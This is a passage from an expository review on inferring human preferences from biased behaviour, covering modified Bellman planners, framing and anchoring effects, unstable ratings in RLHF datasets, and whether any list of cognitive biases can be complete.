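| Does not know of the pit | 1 | 1 |

The last two people planned with the same beliefs about the path, so the observer learns the same lower limit from both. An observer may therefore get the preference right without a correct diagnosis. Participants in Alanqary and colleagues' study seem to have done something similar, since they inferred goals well but recognised unintended actions as unintended only 20 per cent of the time.

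The diagnosis does matter if people overlook things more readily when little depends on them. Suppose the observer is deciding whether the goal is worth 5 or 20. Someone who does not know of the pit takes the path in both cases, so their choice is no evidence of the goal's value. Someone whose attention follows Banerjee and colleagues' formula, with no attentional bias, takes the safe 1 if they think of the pit. If they do not, they take the path, which is really worth −5.1 when the goal is worth 5 and −0.2 when it is worth 20. Overlooking the pit therefore loses them 6.1 in the first case but only 1.2 in the second, and the formula gives it a probability of 0.6 per cent and 46 per cent respectively. Seeing this person on the path multiplies the odds in favour of the more valuable goal by about 74.

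## Sorting biases by the step of planning they change

Researchers modelled most of the biases described so far one at a time. Chan and colleagues replace the list with a rule, which is to take the Bellman equation and alter each of its parts in turn. Their version gives the value of a state, V(s), instead of the value of an action:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)]

The simulated person solves the altered equation by value iteration and acts on the result. Each alteration has one parameter, which sets the strength of the bias.

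| Part altered | Resulting bias | Parameter | Rational when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | Random error (Boltzmann) | β | β grows without limit |
| Transition probabilities | Illusion of control | n | n = 1 |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | ω | ω = 0 |
| Reward | Loss aversion, scope insensitivity | c | never |
| Sum of present and future | Caring only about the peak | α | never |
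| Discounting | Steep exponential discounting | γ | γ equals the environment's own value |
| Discounting | Short planning horizon | h | h grows without limit |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | k | k = 0, if the standard is no discounting |

The altered reward is log(1 + r) for a gain and −c · log(1 + |r|) for a loss. At c = 1 losses count as much as equal gains, but the person is still not rational, because the logarithm shrinks large amounts proportionally more than small ones. A reward of 1,000 counts for less than three times as much as a reward of 10, an example of scope insensitivity, which is a weak response to how much is at stake. The formula also applies the logarithm to each step's reward separately, so ten rewards of 10 count for 24 in total, while a single reward of 100 counts for 4.6.

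The hyperbolic formula replaces the sum in the brackets with (r + V(s′)) / (1 + k V(s′)). If nothing else happens in the meantime, a reward *R* that arrives after *t* steps is then worth R / (1 + ktR), so larger rewards lose value faster. With k = 0.001 per day, a person takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, because the 110 is worth only 99.1 today. If both payments are moved 30 days later, they are worth 25.0 and 24.9, so the person still prefers the 100. The ranking never reverses under this formula, but it does in Evans and colleagues' model, because the values there depend on the delay as well as the state.

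### Judging an experience by its peak

People sometimes judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted, which psychologists call duration neglect. To model this, Chan and colleagues change how the present reward combines with the future:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) · max{ r, (1 − α) r + α V(s′) }

If nothing later is better than the present reward, the state is worth the present reward. If something later is better, the value rises towards it by a fraction α of the difference. At α = 0 the person is greedy and considers only the immediate reward. At α = 1, in a world without chance, the value of a path is the largest single reward along it.

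Suppose someone chooses between four pleasant hours in a garden, worth 3 each, and an amusement park, where three hours of queueing worth 0 lead to a ride worth 7. The garden adds up to 12 and the park to 7. A person with α = 1 compares 3 with 7 and goes to the park, and would still go if the queue were twice as long. An observer who assumes that people add up their rewards will infer that the ride is worth more than 12, while an observer who knows about the bias can infer only that it is worth more than 3. At lower values of α, the distance to the peak also matters. The ride is worth 7α³ at the start, so the person prefers the garden once α falls below about 0.75.

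The formula works badly for unpleasant experiences because it selects the highest reward rather than the most intense one. A dental treatment with moments worth −8, −8 and −2 would count as −2. If the person feels fine afterwards, at 0, the treatment would count as 0, so they would accept any amount of pain as long as it ended. Modelling someone who judges pain by its worst moment requires a minimum in place of the inner maximum. The study that Chan and colleagues cite for duration neglect is about the "peak-end rule", under which the last moment also matters, but their formula gives that moment no special weight.

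*Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also replaces the sum of rewards with a maximum, as a goal for machines. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) shows that the 2020 paper's simple recursion gives the expected peak only when nothing is random. In its example, an agent first receives 6, then chooses between an even chance of 12 or 0 and an even chance of 9 or 7. Counting the 6 already received, the expected peak is (12 + 6)/2 = 9 for the riskier option and (9 + 7)/2 = 8 for the safer one. The simple recursion favours the safer option because it values the second stage on its own, at 6 for the riskier option and 8 for the safer one.

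Veviurko and colleagues correct this by adding the best reward so far as an extra variable. An accurate model of a person who cares only about the peak therefore has to include what has already happened to them.

### What the rule adds to a list

Going through the equation part by part suggests alterations that nobody has looked for. The minimum just mentioned is one. Others might be a maximum over only the first few actions that come to mind, or a discount factor that differs between gains and losses. Researchers would still have to test whether people plan in these ways.

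The rule also lets us compare how serious different biases are. We can't compare n = 1.5 with c = 0.05 directly because the parameters have different units, but we can compare the losses they cause. On the path beside the pit from the previous section, with a goal worth 10, a person with n = 1.5 takes the path because they overestimate the chance of success. A person with c = 0.05 knows the odds but takes it too because they hardly mind losses. Both give up a safe 1 for a path worth −3.4, a loss of 4.4. This comparison holds only for one environment. Where nothing is random, the illusion of control has no effect, but a distorted reward can still change what someone does.

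*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) uses a similar scheme to help people change their behaviour. It models a person who plans perfectly but with distorted rewards or a distorted discount factor, and so may never reach their goal. An AI system then learns to intervene on these distortions. Distinguishing the two kinds of distortion is useful because someone who discounts too steeply needs different help from someone who finds the first step too unpleasant.

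### Wording, anchors and menus

Every planner in the table gives the same policy for the same world model and reward function, so none of them can produce framing effects, in which two descriptions of one situation lead to different choices. For example, a doctor can say that an operation has a 90 per cent survival rate or a 10 per cent mortality rate. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Tversky and Kahneman in which people chose differently depending on such wording.

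A model can include framing by making the description part of the state, so that "operation, described by survival" and "operation, described by mortality" are separate states. But the reward function could then differ between them, and an observer could conclude that the patient values survival more when the doctor mentions it. To treat the wording's effect on the patient's choice as a bias, the observer has to assume that wording can't change the reward.

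Even that assumption does not determine the preference. If a patient accepts such operations 80 per cent of the time after the survival wording and 40 per cent after the mortality wording, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 gives differences in value of 1.39 and −0.41. If the two wordings shift the value equally in opposite directions, the true difference is 0.49. If only the mortality wording distorts the choice, it is 1.39, and if only the survival wording does, it is −0.41. The observer therefore needs a further normative assumption about which wording leads people to judge well.

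Anchoring occurs when a number someone has recently seen pulls their own estimate towards it. According to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the people who collected the PRISM ratings, discussed below, hid the numerical scores from participants for this reason. To represent anchoring, a model has to include the number in the state and give the planner a rule for how strongly it pulls. If a person's answer is 70 per cent their own valuation and 30 per cent the anchor, someone who values an item at 40 will say 58 after seeing 100 and 31 after seeing 10. An observer who recorded both anchors and knows that the pull is linear can work back to 40. In practice, it is hard to know what to record, because the number may have nothing to do with the item. The language-model judge that Horter and colleagues use has an advantage here because it can detect an anchor that nobody listed.

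Menu effects need a different change. For example, someone might buy a small coffee on 60 per cent of days and a large one on 40 per cent. The cafe then adds a medium at almost the price of the large, which makes the large look like a bargain, and the person now buys the large on 60 per cent of days, the small on 30 and the medium on 10. Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio of small to large depends only on their two values, so it should stay at 3 to 2. With the medium at 10 per cent, that would give 54 per cent small and 36 per cent large.

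Adding the menu to the state does not help by itself, because a large coffee still costs and tastes the same. The value of each action has to depend on the other actions available, which the Bellman equation doesn't allow. How people are asked can also matter. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher rating, so the planner would also have to depend on whether the person is choosing or rating.

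### Habits and learners

A driver who has moved house may still take the old exit on the way home. Unlike the parameters in the table, which apply everywhere, this habit affects only one junction. A planner can in principle include such a habit. For one of their proofs, Chan and colleagues construct a planner that numbers all possible policies and follows the one whose number matches the reward parameter. But their rule for generating biases changes the whole calculation, so it does not produce such habits.

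The obvious addition is a bonus for taking the old exit, included in the planner but not in the reward function. To distinguish this bonus from a preference for the exit, an observer needs a normative assumption, such as that drivers care where they end up and not which exit they take. The observer also can't infer the driver's habits on other roads from this bonus, so they have to learn each habit separately.

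The equation also describes someone whose values have settled. A person who is still learning may act differently in the same situation from one week to the next, with no change in what they want. Modeling this requires a state that includes what the person has learned so far and a planner with a rule for updating it. In Q-learning, a standard machine-learning method, the agent moves its estimate of an action's value part of the way towards each new result. *CM-DQN* (2024) uses this kind of learner to simulate confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes.

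A simple version has two learning rates. A person moves their estimate of a restaurant they chose 30 per cent of the way towards the new result after a good meal, but only 10 per cent after a bad one. If good meals are worth 1, bad meals 0, and half the meals are good, the estimate settles at an average of 0.75, although the true average is 0.5. The person will usually choose this restaurant over one where every meal is worth 0.6. An observer who sees only the later visits might infer a taste for risk or general optimism. Seeing the early visits would help, because they show the preference growing as the person learns.

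### When there is no settled preference

All these additions assume that the person has a preference for the observer to recover. *Position* argues that this may not be true for many human ratings used in RLHF. Ghafouri and colleagues start from decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions at different times correlated only weakly. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and gave an answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

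Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a spectrum according to how much they reveal about what a person values:

- **Non-attitudes** reveal nothing, because the person had no preference and answered only to complete the task. They recommend excluding these or giving them little weight.
- **Constructed preferences** reveal something. The person forms a judgement on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and might judge differently on another day. Better questions may help.
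- **Genuine preferences** reveal the most. They tend to stay stable over time and across wordings, and to predict what the person does.

They treat measurement artifacts, such as someone misunderstanding the scale, separately. They accept that a person who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that clear differences in quality usually produce sound ratings. Even consistent ratings may not measure what was intended, since one person may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

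In their notation, a person's preference between two options is 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means that none exists. A Bayesian observer who considers only reward functions cannot represent ∅. It is easy to add ∅ as a hypothesis but hard to confirm it, because someone with no preference, someone who values both options equally, and someone who has a strong preference but chooses with β = 0 may all pick each option half the time. An assistant could give either option to the person who values both equally. It could do real harm by giving the wrong one to the person with a strong preference, and there is no right option for the person with no preference.

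Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable responses in two datasets. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) introduced one of them, PRISM, in which 1,500 people rated answers from language models, often on controversial subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person had rated the same answer from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an answer that could seem either balanced or evasive.

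The classification is a judgement about what people could plausibly care about, and other readers might sort the cases differently. Participants also rated up to four answers side by side, so a greeting might get 100 next to poor replies and 10 next to better ones. If the participant had a real preference, that difference would be a menu effect. The 44 cases also don't show how common instability is. In the main analysis, ratings differ by at least 15 points in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, they differ by that much in 55 per cent of about 44,000 pairs.

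The second dataset is from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning, and 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, one person gave 100 and 0, and the group averages were 80 and 65, which looks like a framing effect. For two questions about reverse-engineering software, 22 per cent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. Those differences cancelled out across people, which fits random error better than a shared response to wording.

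In the best-known result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. They drew groups of five raters at random and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the group rated it above the midpoint. But their appendix gives 17 reversals out of 150 (11.3 per cent) when only the more consistent half of raters remains, and another 11 when only the less consistent half remains. The headline figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 18.7 per cent, but only the 17 result from removing inconsistent raters.

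"Inconsistent" also has an unusual meaning here. For each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variation in a person's ratings by the variation in random sets of that person's ratings. The measure doesn't use repeated questions. A person who rates five prompts about weapons at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they differ in danger could look as inconsistent as someone answering at random, while a person who gives all five 90 without reading past the topic would look very consistent.

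This is a serious problem with PluriHarms, because Li and colleagues designed the prompts to range from harmless to clearly harmful. They also chose mostly borderline cases, where removing any half of the raters could easily reverse a narrow majority. The more consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that inconsistency biases the results towards leniency. The gap could equally arise because people who distinguish mild requests from severe ones give the mild ones lower scores. In the researchers' own model, the measure varies more between themes than between people, as expected if it partly reflects the prompts.

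In response to other objections, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because people who pass attention checks are also inconsistent. They also argue that a richer noise model wouldn't solve the problem, because a missing preference calls for different treatment from a noisy one. They leave open how common these problems are and whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

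There is also evidence that PRISM ratings contain real information. Two years after the original study, Kirk and colleagues invited participants back, and 530 of them compared several models without knowing which was which. They preferred models trained on PRISM ratings to a generic model, which would be hard to explain if the ratings were mostly noise. But training on each person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. The trained models were also wordier, more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend. Part of what the ratings captured may therefore be a shared liking for these traits, which people reward in a short conversation but might not want in the long run.

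## The argument that no list of biases can be assumed complete

Chan and colleagues' rule generates biases that nobody had thought to list, but habits, anchors and the effects of wording still fall outside it. Researchers could add each of these and then discover something else. People who call a list of biases incomplete may be making any of three claims:

- The lists now in use leave out real biases.
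- Nobody can know that a list is complete, even if it happens to be.
- No finite list could be complete.

The lists in use leave out well-known biases. Shah and colleagues mention two that they did not give to their simulated demonstrators. The availability heuristic is the tendency to think an event more likely if examples come easily to mind, and the recency effect is the tendency to think recent events more probable. Both depend so heavily on context that they had no obvious counterpart in a grid maze.

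The claim that no finite list could be complete is much stronger, and nobody has proved it. A person makes a finite number of decisions in a lifetime, so a long enough description would cover them all. A short list can also cover a great deal if its entries are broad, such as "has false beliefs about the effects of actions".

Shah and colleagues want to learn biases from data because nobody knows all the possible biases in advance. They need only this claim about knowledge, which would be true even if an existing list happened to be complete. It would stop being true if psychologists found a theory of the mind from which every bias followed. Four arguments support the claim, and they differ a lot in strength.

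### Counting the possible planners

Armstrong and Mindermann define a planner as something that gives a policy for every possible reward function, so even a tiny world allows a great many planners. With three states and two actions, a policy picks one of two actions in each state, so there are 2³ = 8 policies. If every reward is either 0 or 1, a reward function assigns one of two numbers to each of the six state-action pairs, so there are 2⁶ = 64 reward functions. A planner assigns one of the 8 policies to each of the 64 reward functions, so there are 8⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷, planners. A list of a dozen biases, each with a thousand settings of its parameter, covers at most 12,000 of them.

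The obvious objection is that people match only a tiny fraction of these planners, because in most of them what the person does has no sensible connection with what they want. Suppose a person looks only at the immediate rewards of the two available actions and follows the same rule in every state. The two rewards can take four combinations, and the rule picks one of two actions for each, so only 2⁴ = 16 planners remain. If the person also never picks the action with the lower immediate reward, four remain, differing only in how they break ties.

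Real people violate these assumptions, since they plan ahead and have habits that affect a single road junction. But the example shows that a few assumptions can greatly reduce the number of possible planners. The count is therefore a good reason to think that nobody can learn a planner without assuming something about it, but it gives little reason to think that people have unlisted biases, because only evidence about people can show which planners they have.

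### What experiments bring to light

Psychologists have found many biases by setting problems to which they knew the right answer. For example, if every outcome of one gamble is worse than every outcome of another, anyone who prefers more money to less makes a mistake by choosing the first. Nobody knows the right answer in the same way when someone is choosing a career or deciding whether to have children, so this method would miss a bias that affected only such decisions.

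Experimenters have also tended to use few problems. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) point out that influential papers on risky choice relied on a few dozen problems, and that the largest earlier collection had fewer than 300.

A prediction competition in 2015 shows why success on a list of known effects can mislead. The organisers asked for one model that would reproduce 14 classic choice biases and predict how people choose between gambles. Noti, Levi and colleagues (2016), in *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning*, gave a standard learning algorithm some features drawn from psychology, and it reproduced all 14. BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), a psychological model, was among the best in the competition and did better than its rivals on small collections of choices. Peterson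 and colleagues later gathered many more choices and found that a neural network predicted them better than BEAST did, so people's choices had systematic patterns that BEAST had missed.

This is a better argument than the one based on the count of planners, because it concerns how people came to know about biases. An optimist could still reply that the same mental processes probably handle decisions about gambles and careers, so the biases found with gambles may be the ones that matter elsewhere. To rely on that reply, an observer would need to know what those processes are.

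### Differences between tasks and between people

Shah and colleagues assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments, and they call this a strong assumption. They write that people probably have different biases in different tasks because people may use rules of thumb suited to each one.

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, provide evidence from simple games in which two players each choose between two options and their choices together determine what both receive. The researchers collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 such games. They built a model that combined three familiar departures from the standard theory: random error, risk aversion and shallow reasoning about the other player. The model improved on random guessing by 82 per cent as much as a neural network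 did.

Letting the strength of these departures vary by game closed most of the remaining gap, raising the figure to 97 per cent. Random error in people's own choices mattered more than the error they expected from their opponents. In complicated games, people responded less reliably to differences in value. An index of complexity correlated weakly (0.21) with how long people took to decide. The model had mainly lacked a rule for how strongly a known bias acts in each game. A list could therefore name every bias and still be incomplete, because an observer also needs to know when each one operates.

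People also differ. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on choices between gambles from laboratory studies in Israel. Its squared error, multiplied by 100, was 0.53 on new laboratory problems but 2.77 on the problems that Peterson and colleagues had given to people online. A network trained on the online choices also did worse on the laboratory data than on its own test set.

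Thomas and colleagues noticed that the online participants split more evenly between the options, even when one gamble was clearly better. They modelled some participants as guessing and added noise to the choices of the rest. This reduced the error on the online data from 2.77 to 1.53, and they conclude that noise accounts for more than half of the discrepancy. Much of the difference between the two groups may therefore be random error, which every list already includes, but the rest has no agreed explanation.

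### How an unlisted bias can pass for a preference

A model that omits a bias can still fit the data well. Suppose an employer enrols all staff in pension fund A but lets them switch to fund B, and 80 per cent stay in A. Many people keep whatever option they are given, but the observer's list of biases does not include this tendency. Using the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the observer infers a difference in value of 1.39 in favour of A, the same size as in the example of eight evenings out of ten. The model then predicts that 80 per cent will stay in A, which matches what happened, so nothing in the fit suggests that a bias is missing.

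If the employer later makes B the default and 80 per cent stay in B, the model fails, because it predicted 20 per cent. Varying the circumstances can therefore expose a gap in the list of biases. But the observer can also repair the model without adding a bias, by assuming that A and B are equally good and that the paperwork of switching has a disutility of 1.39. This fits both years perfectly, and it may be true for some of the staff.

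The strongest argument that nobody can know a list of biases is complete is that a preference and a bias can explain the same behaviour, as with the daily smoker described earlier. Scientists usually discover that a model lacks something when it predicts badly, but an observer whose list is missing a bias can remove the bad predictions by adding a preference.

### What the psychological catalogues contain

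Psychologists have named far more biases than anyone has modelled for preference inference. *A Task-Based Taxonomy of Cognitive Biases for Information Visualization* (Dimara, Franconeri and colleagues, 2020) sorts 154 of them into seven groups by what a person is doing when the bias appears, such as estimating, deciding or recalling. Armstrong and Mindermann mention time inconsistency, loss aversion and "hundreds of others". Formal planners exist for perhaps a dozen. These counts overstate the gap, because many named biases concern memory or opinions about other people and might never affect the choices an observer records.

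The names also overlap, and several researchers have tried to derive many biases from a few mechanisms. Hilbert (2012) argues in *Toward a Synthesis of Cognitive Biases* that noise in memory can produce at least eight of them. For example, suppose that one time in five a person forgets how often something happened and substitutes a guess that averages 50 per cent. On average, they will remember a frequency of 90 per cent as 82 per cent, and a frequency of 10 per cent as 18 per cent. Psychologists call this excessive caution at both ends conservatism. If ten exclusive outcomes each have a probability of 10 per cent, the same person's estimates will add up to 180 per cent on average. Psychologists use a separate name, subadditivity, when people give the parts more probability than the whole.

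Oeberst and Imhoff (2023), in *Toward Parsimony in Bias Research*, trace another set of biases to people's tendency to process information in line with what they already believe. Someone who believes that they see the world correctly will tend to think they are less biased than other people and to find neutral news coverage hostile to their own side. On this account, one belief produces two biases that psychologists have studied separately.

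Attempts to explain many biases by a few mechanisms could in principle undermine the claim that nobody can know a list is complete. If a few mechanisms produced every bias, a list of those mechanisms could be short and complete, and psychologists would have a theory to show why. So far, each proposal covers only a small part of the known biases. Each also starts from biases that were already known, so it would be more convincing if it predicted a new one that experimenters then found.

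Resource rationality, a more ambitious approach, holds that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, and that many biases result from sensible shortcuts. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it could explain many biases as the best use of limited computation in the environments where people evolved, and that an observer could use it to work out which planners to expect. But they think doing this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that the approach assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they call certainly false.

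A list of biases can also include effects that don't replicate. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated tests of 13 psychological effects with 36 groups of participants. Anchoring and the effect of framing outcomes as gains or losses held up well. Two supposed effects of small cues did not: that a picture of a flag shifts people's political attitudes, and that a picture of money shifts their views of society. An observer who had corrected for those two effects would have misread people's preferences.

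The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer instead argues in *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) that researchers see biases where people make no error. Many people think that a few tosses of a coin are more likely to contain heads-heads-tails than three heads in a row. Researchers have called this a mistake, because any three given tosses are equally likely to produce either pattern. But of the 16 possible sequences of four tosses, four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain three heads in a row, so people who are thinking of a short run like this are right.

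Removing false entries makes a catalogue more accurate but does not help find missing biases. The catalogues therefore do not much change the argument. There is good evidence that the lists in use are incomplete, and no theory that would let anyone certify a better list as complete.

### Measuring how much a theory misses

It might still be possible to measure how much a list leaves out without knowing what is missing. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, propose a way to do this. A theory's prediction error by itself is hard to interpret, because some behaviour is unpredictable for any theory. They therefore compare the theory with a naive rule and with the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

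completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error)

A lookup table gives an estimate of the lowest achievable error. In one data set, 179 students stated the sure amount they considered equal in value to each of 50 lotteries. For each lottery, the table predicts the average answer in the training data. Given enough answers per lottery, no rule that uses only the prizes and probabilities can do much better, even though the table contains no theory.

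The table gives mean squared errors for lotteries and coin sequences, and the share of choices in games that were predicted wrongly.

| Behaviour and theory | Naive error | Theory's error | Lowest achievable | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Lotteries, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| Games where no option is always worse | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
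| Games with one clearly attractive option | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| Imitating a coin | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

One theory of how people play games assumes that players reason a limited number of steps ahead. In practice, it always predicted that players would choose the option that does best against an opponent who chooses at random. It missed about a third of the predictable behaviour in one set of games and almost none in another, so a theory's completeness depends on which problems the experimenters choose.

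For the coin sequences, people wrote strings of eight heads and tails meant to look random, and the researchers predicted the last entry from the first seven. The theory is a version of the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect heads to be followed by tails. The errors imply that its completeness is 14 per cent, although the paper's introduction says 24. A lookup table using only the number of heads so far reached 59 per cent. People therefore depart from randomness in systematic ways that the leading models of this bias do not describe, so something is missing from those models even though nobody has yet named it.

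A score near 100 per cent is harder to interpret. The lookup table is based only on what the researchers recorded, so unrecorded influences, such as a person's mood or the order of the questions, count as noise. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted people into three groups by their answers to a few lotteries, the lowest achievable error fell from about 66 to about 55. The comparison is rough because the test lotteries and participants differed, but some of the apparent noise was probably differences between people. Prospect theory was 95 per cent complete for two-outcome lotteries described by their prizes and probabilities, but Fudenberg and colleagues warn against assuming the same for more complicated lotteries.

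A flexible theory may also score well because it could have fitted almost anything. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tests this by scoring theories before fitting them to the data, with parameters drawn from the range that earlier studies support. Prospect theory keeps 66 per cent of the completeness it has after fitting. Expected utility keeps 85 per cent, though its completeness after fitting is lower. Disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results that fall short of what they expected, keeps only 3 per cent. Einsiedler finds that the formulas alone exclude little conceivable behaviour, and that the parameter values account for most of what the theories rule out.

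This flexibility lets a theory fit behaviour caused by a bias that the theory leaves out. Suppose a person prices gambles at their expected value, but one time in five carelessly gives the middle of the price range, 50. On average, they will value a 10 per cent chance of 100 at 18 and a 90 per cent chance at 82. Prospect theory can fit these values closely with its usual probability weighting. It would get a high completeness score even though the person does not distort probabilities.

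### Theories learned from thousands of choices

A lookup table needs many answers to each problem, so it can't predict answers to new problems. Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, argued that machine learning could make such predictions but lacked data, and presented over 240,000 judgements on more than 13,000 problems. Peterson and colleagues then used 9,831 problems to search whole classes of theories.

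They began with strict assumptions and relaxed them in stages. At each stage, a neural network learned the parts of the theory that a researcher would normally specify by hand. In the expected-utility version, for example, the network could learn any utility curve but had to average the utilities, weighted by their probabilities. The least restricted network received both gambles and could combine the numbers in any way. The table gives the share of problems in which each model correctly predicted which gamble most people would choose.

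| What the model may learn | Correct |
|---|---|
| A utility curve | 81.4% |
| A utility curve and probability weights | 82.3% |
| When to use each of two curves and two sets of weights | 84.2% |
| Anything | 84.8% |

Peterson and colleagues also tried 21 other well-known theories, and none did better than prospect theory. The largest improvement came from letting the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer, which is similar to the menu effects in the previous section. Economists and psychologists have studied choices between gambles for almost 300 years. A commentary in *Science*, quoted by the NOMIS Foundation, describes dozens of competing theories with much redundancy and little consensus. If these theories left out a substantial effect in the most thoroughly studied kind of choice, a list of biases in everyday choices is unlikely to be complete.

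However, the improvement over prospect theory is only about 2.5 percentage points, and part of it may be specific to these participants. One of the largest differences between the unrestricted network and the older theories appeared when one gamble was clearly worse. For those problems, the third model in the table predicts a fixed chance that people choose the worse gamble. Thomas and colleagues found that these are also the problems where online participants look most like people who are guessing. Peterson and colleagues replicated their main findings with 1,000 problems and new participants, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but does not rule out guessing.

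Which theory predicted best also depended on the amount of data. On samples the size of earlier experiments, theories designed by people predicted better than the neural networks, and the modern form of prospect theory predicted better than a simpler one. With more data, both results reversed. Peterson and colleagues suggest that psychological theories may have stayed simple because researchers had too few observations to support more complex ones. If so, the length of a list of biases partly reflects how much data psychologists had when they wrote it.

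Older theories remain useful even when more data is available. The third model in the table uses ordinary utility curves and probability weights, yet it nearly matches the unrestricted network and needs less data. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) similarly concludes that machine learning predicts decisions better than psychological theories when there is enough data, but that psychological theory is likely to improve the predictions further.

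### Centaur and its critics

Centaur, a model first presented in 2024, extends this approach well beyond gambles. Its developers trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B further on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychological experiments. From a description of an experiment in ordinary language, it predicts what a participant will do. It predicted the behavior of people left out of the training data better than existing cognitive models did, and it still predicted well when the developers changed a task's cover story or structure.

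According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's developers consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition because they take its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it resembles the mechanisms of the human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls this a category error. Centaur does not specify any mechanisms of cognition, so improving it could lead to a unified model of behaviour but not to a theory of how people think.

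Whether or not Centaur counts as a theory, this criticism matters for preference inference, because an observer needs to know what a person wants and Centaur predicts only what they do. Researchers could still use Centaur to find missing biases, as Peterson and colleagues used their unrestricted network. They could look for experiments in which Centaur predicts people much better than a planner built from listed biases does, then try to work out why. But Centaur's training data come from experiments that psychologists chose to run and that could be described in writing, so it could also miss a bias that appears only outside such experiments.

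### Why predicting every choice would not be enough

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, published in 2020, shows that finding a new pattern still leaves questions to settle. It uses part of the Moral Machine data set, which has about 40 million answers to dilemmas about whom a driverless car should spare in an accident. The study identifies three patterns and confirms them independently. One is that people treat criminals as less worth saving, which the study calls criminal dehumanization.

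This pattern may be a prejudice that people would reject if they thought about it, or it may be part of what they value. A model could predict all 40 million answers equally well under either interpretation, but someone programming the car would have to choose one.

The coin task is different because the instructions gave people a goal, which was to imitate a fair coin, and they were paid only if their sequences did not look obviously human. A systematic pattern in their sequences is therefore a failure to meet that goal, and the low completeness of the existing models means they miss most of the bias. For lotteries, nobody told people how much risk to accept, so prospect theory's 95 per cent measures only how well it describes their choices. The figure would be the same whether every departure from the average payoff were an error or none were.

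## What a wrong or missing bias does to the inferred preferences

Any list of biases may be incomplete, so it matters how much harm a missing bias can do. Misspecification is a mismatch between the planner an algorithm assumes and the one the demonstrator has. It can happen because the algorithm leaves out a bias or includes the right bias at the wrong strength. The effect ranges from hardly changing the inferred preferences to leaving the observer further from the truth than before seeing any behaviour.

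### Why the better predictor can be wrong about preferences

Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer can also be wrong about a person's circumstances. If someone walks 40 minutes to work and the observer doesn't know that the bus service has closed, the observer will conclude that this person likes walking or dislikes buses. Short records can also mislead an observer, who may see a student reading course notes every evening but never see the exam.

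Forgetting is harder to model, since people forget some things and remember others. If someone keeps forgetting their password, an algorithm with no model of forgetting might infer that they intend to keep resetting it.

Checking predictions does not reliably expose these errors. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who does a boring task for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. Suppose that in one model the person enjoys boring tasks and does the task each day with probability 0.99. This model gives the whole record a probability of 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 = 0.0037. A second model includes the goal but is slightly wrong about how the task leads to it, so it gives the person's actual behaviour a probability of 0.93 each day and the whole record a probability of 0.93¹⁰⁰ = 0.0007. An observer who began with even odds would favour the first model, which is wrong about the person's preferences, by about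 5 to 1.

The wrong model fails if a shortcut to the goal appears, because it predicts that the person will continue the boring task. Steinhardt and Evans therefore suggest giving more weight to predictions that depend closely on the reward.

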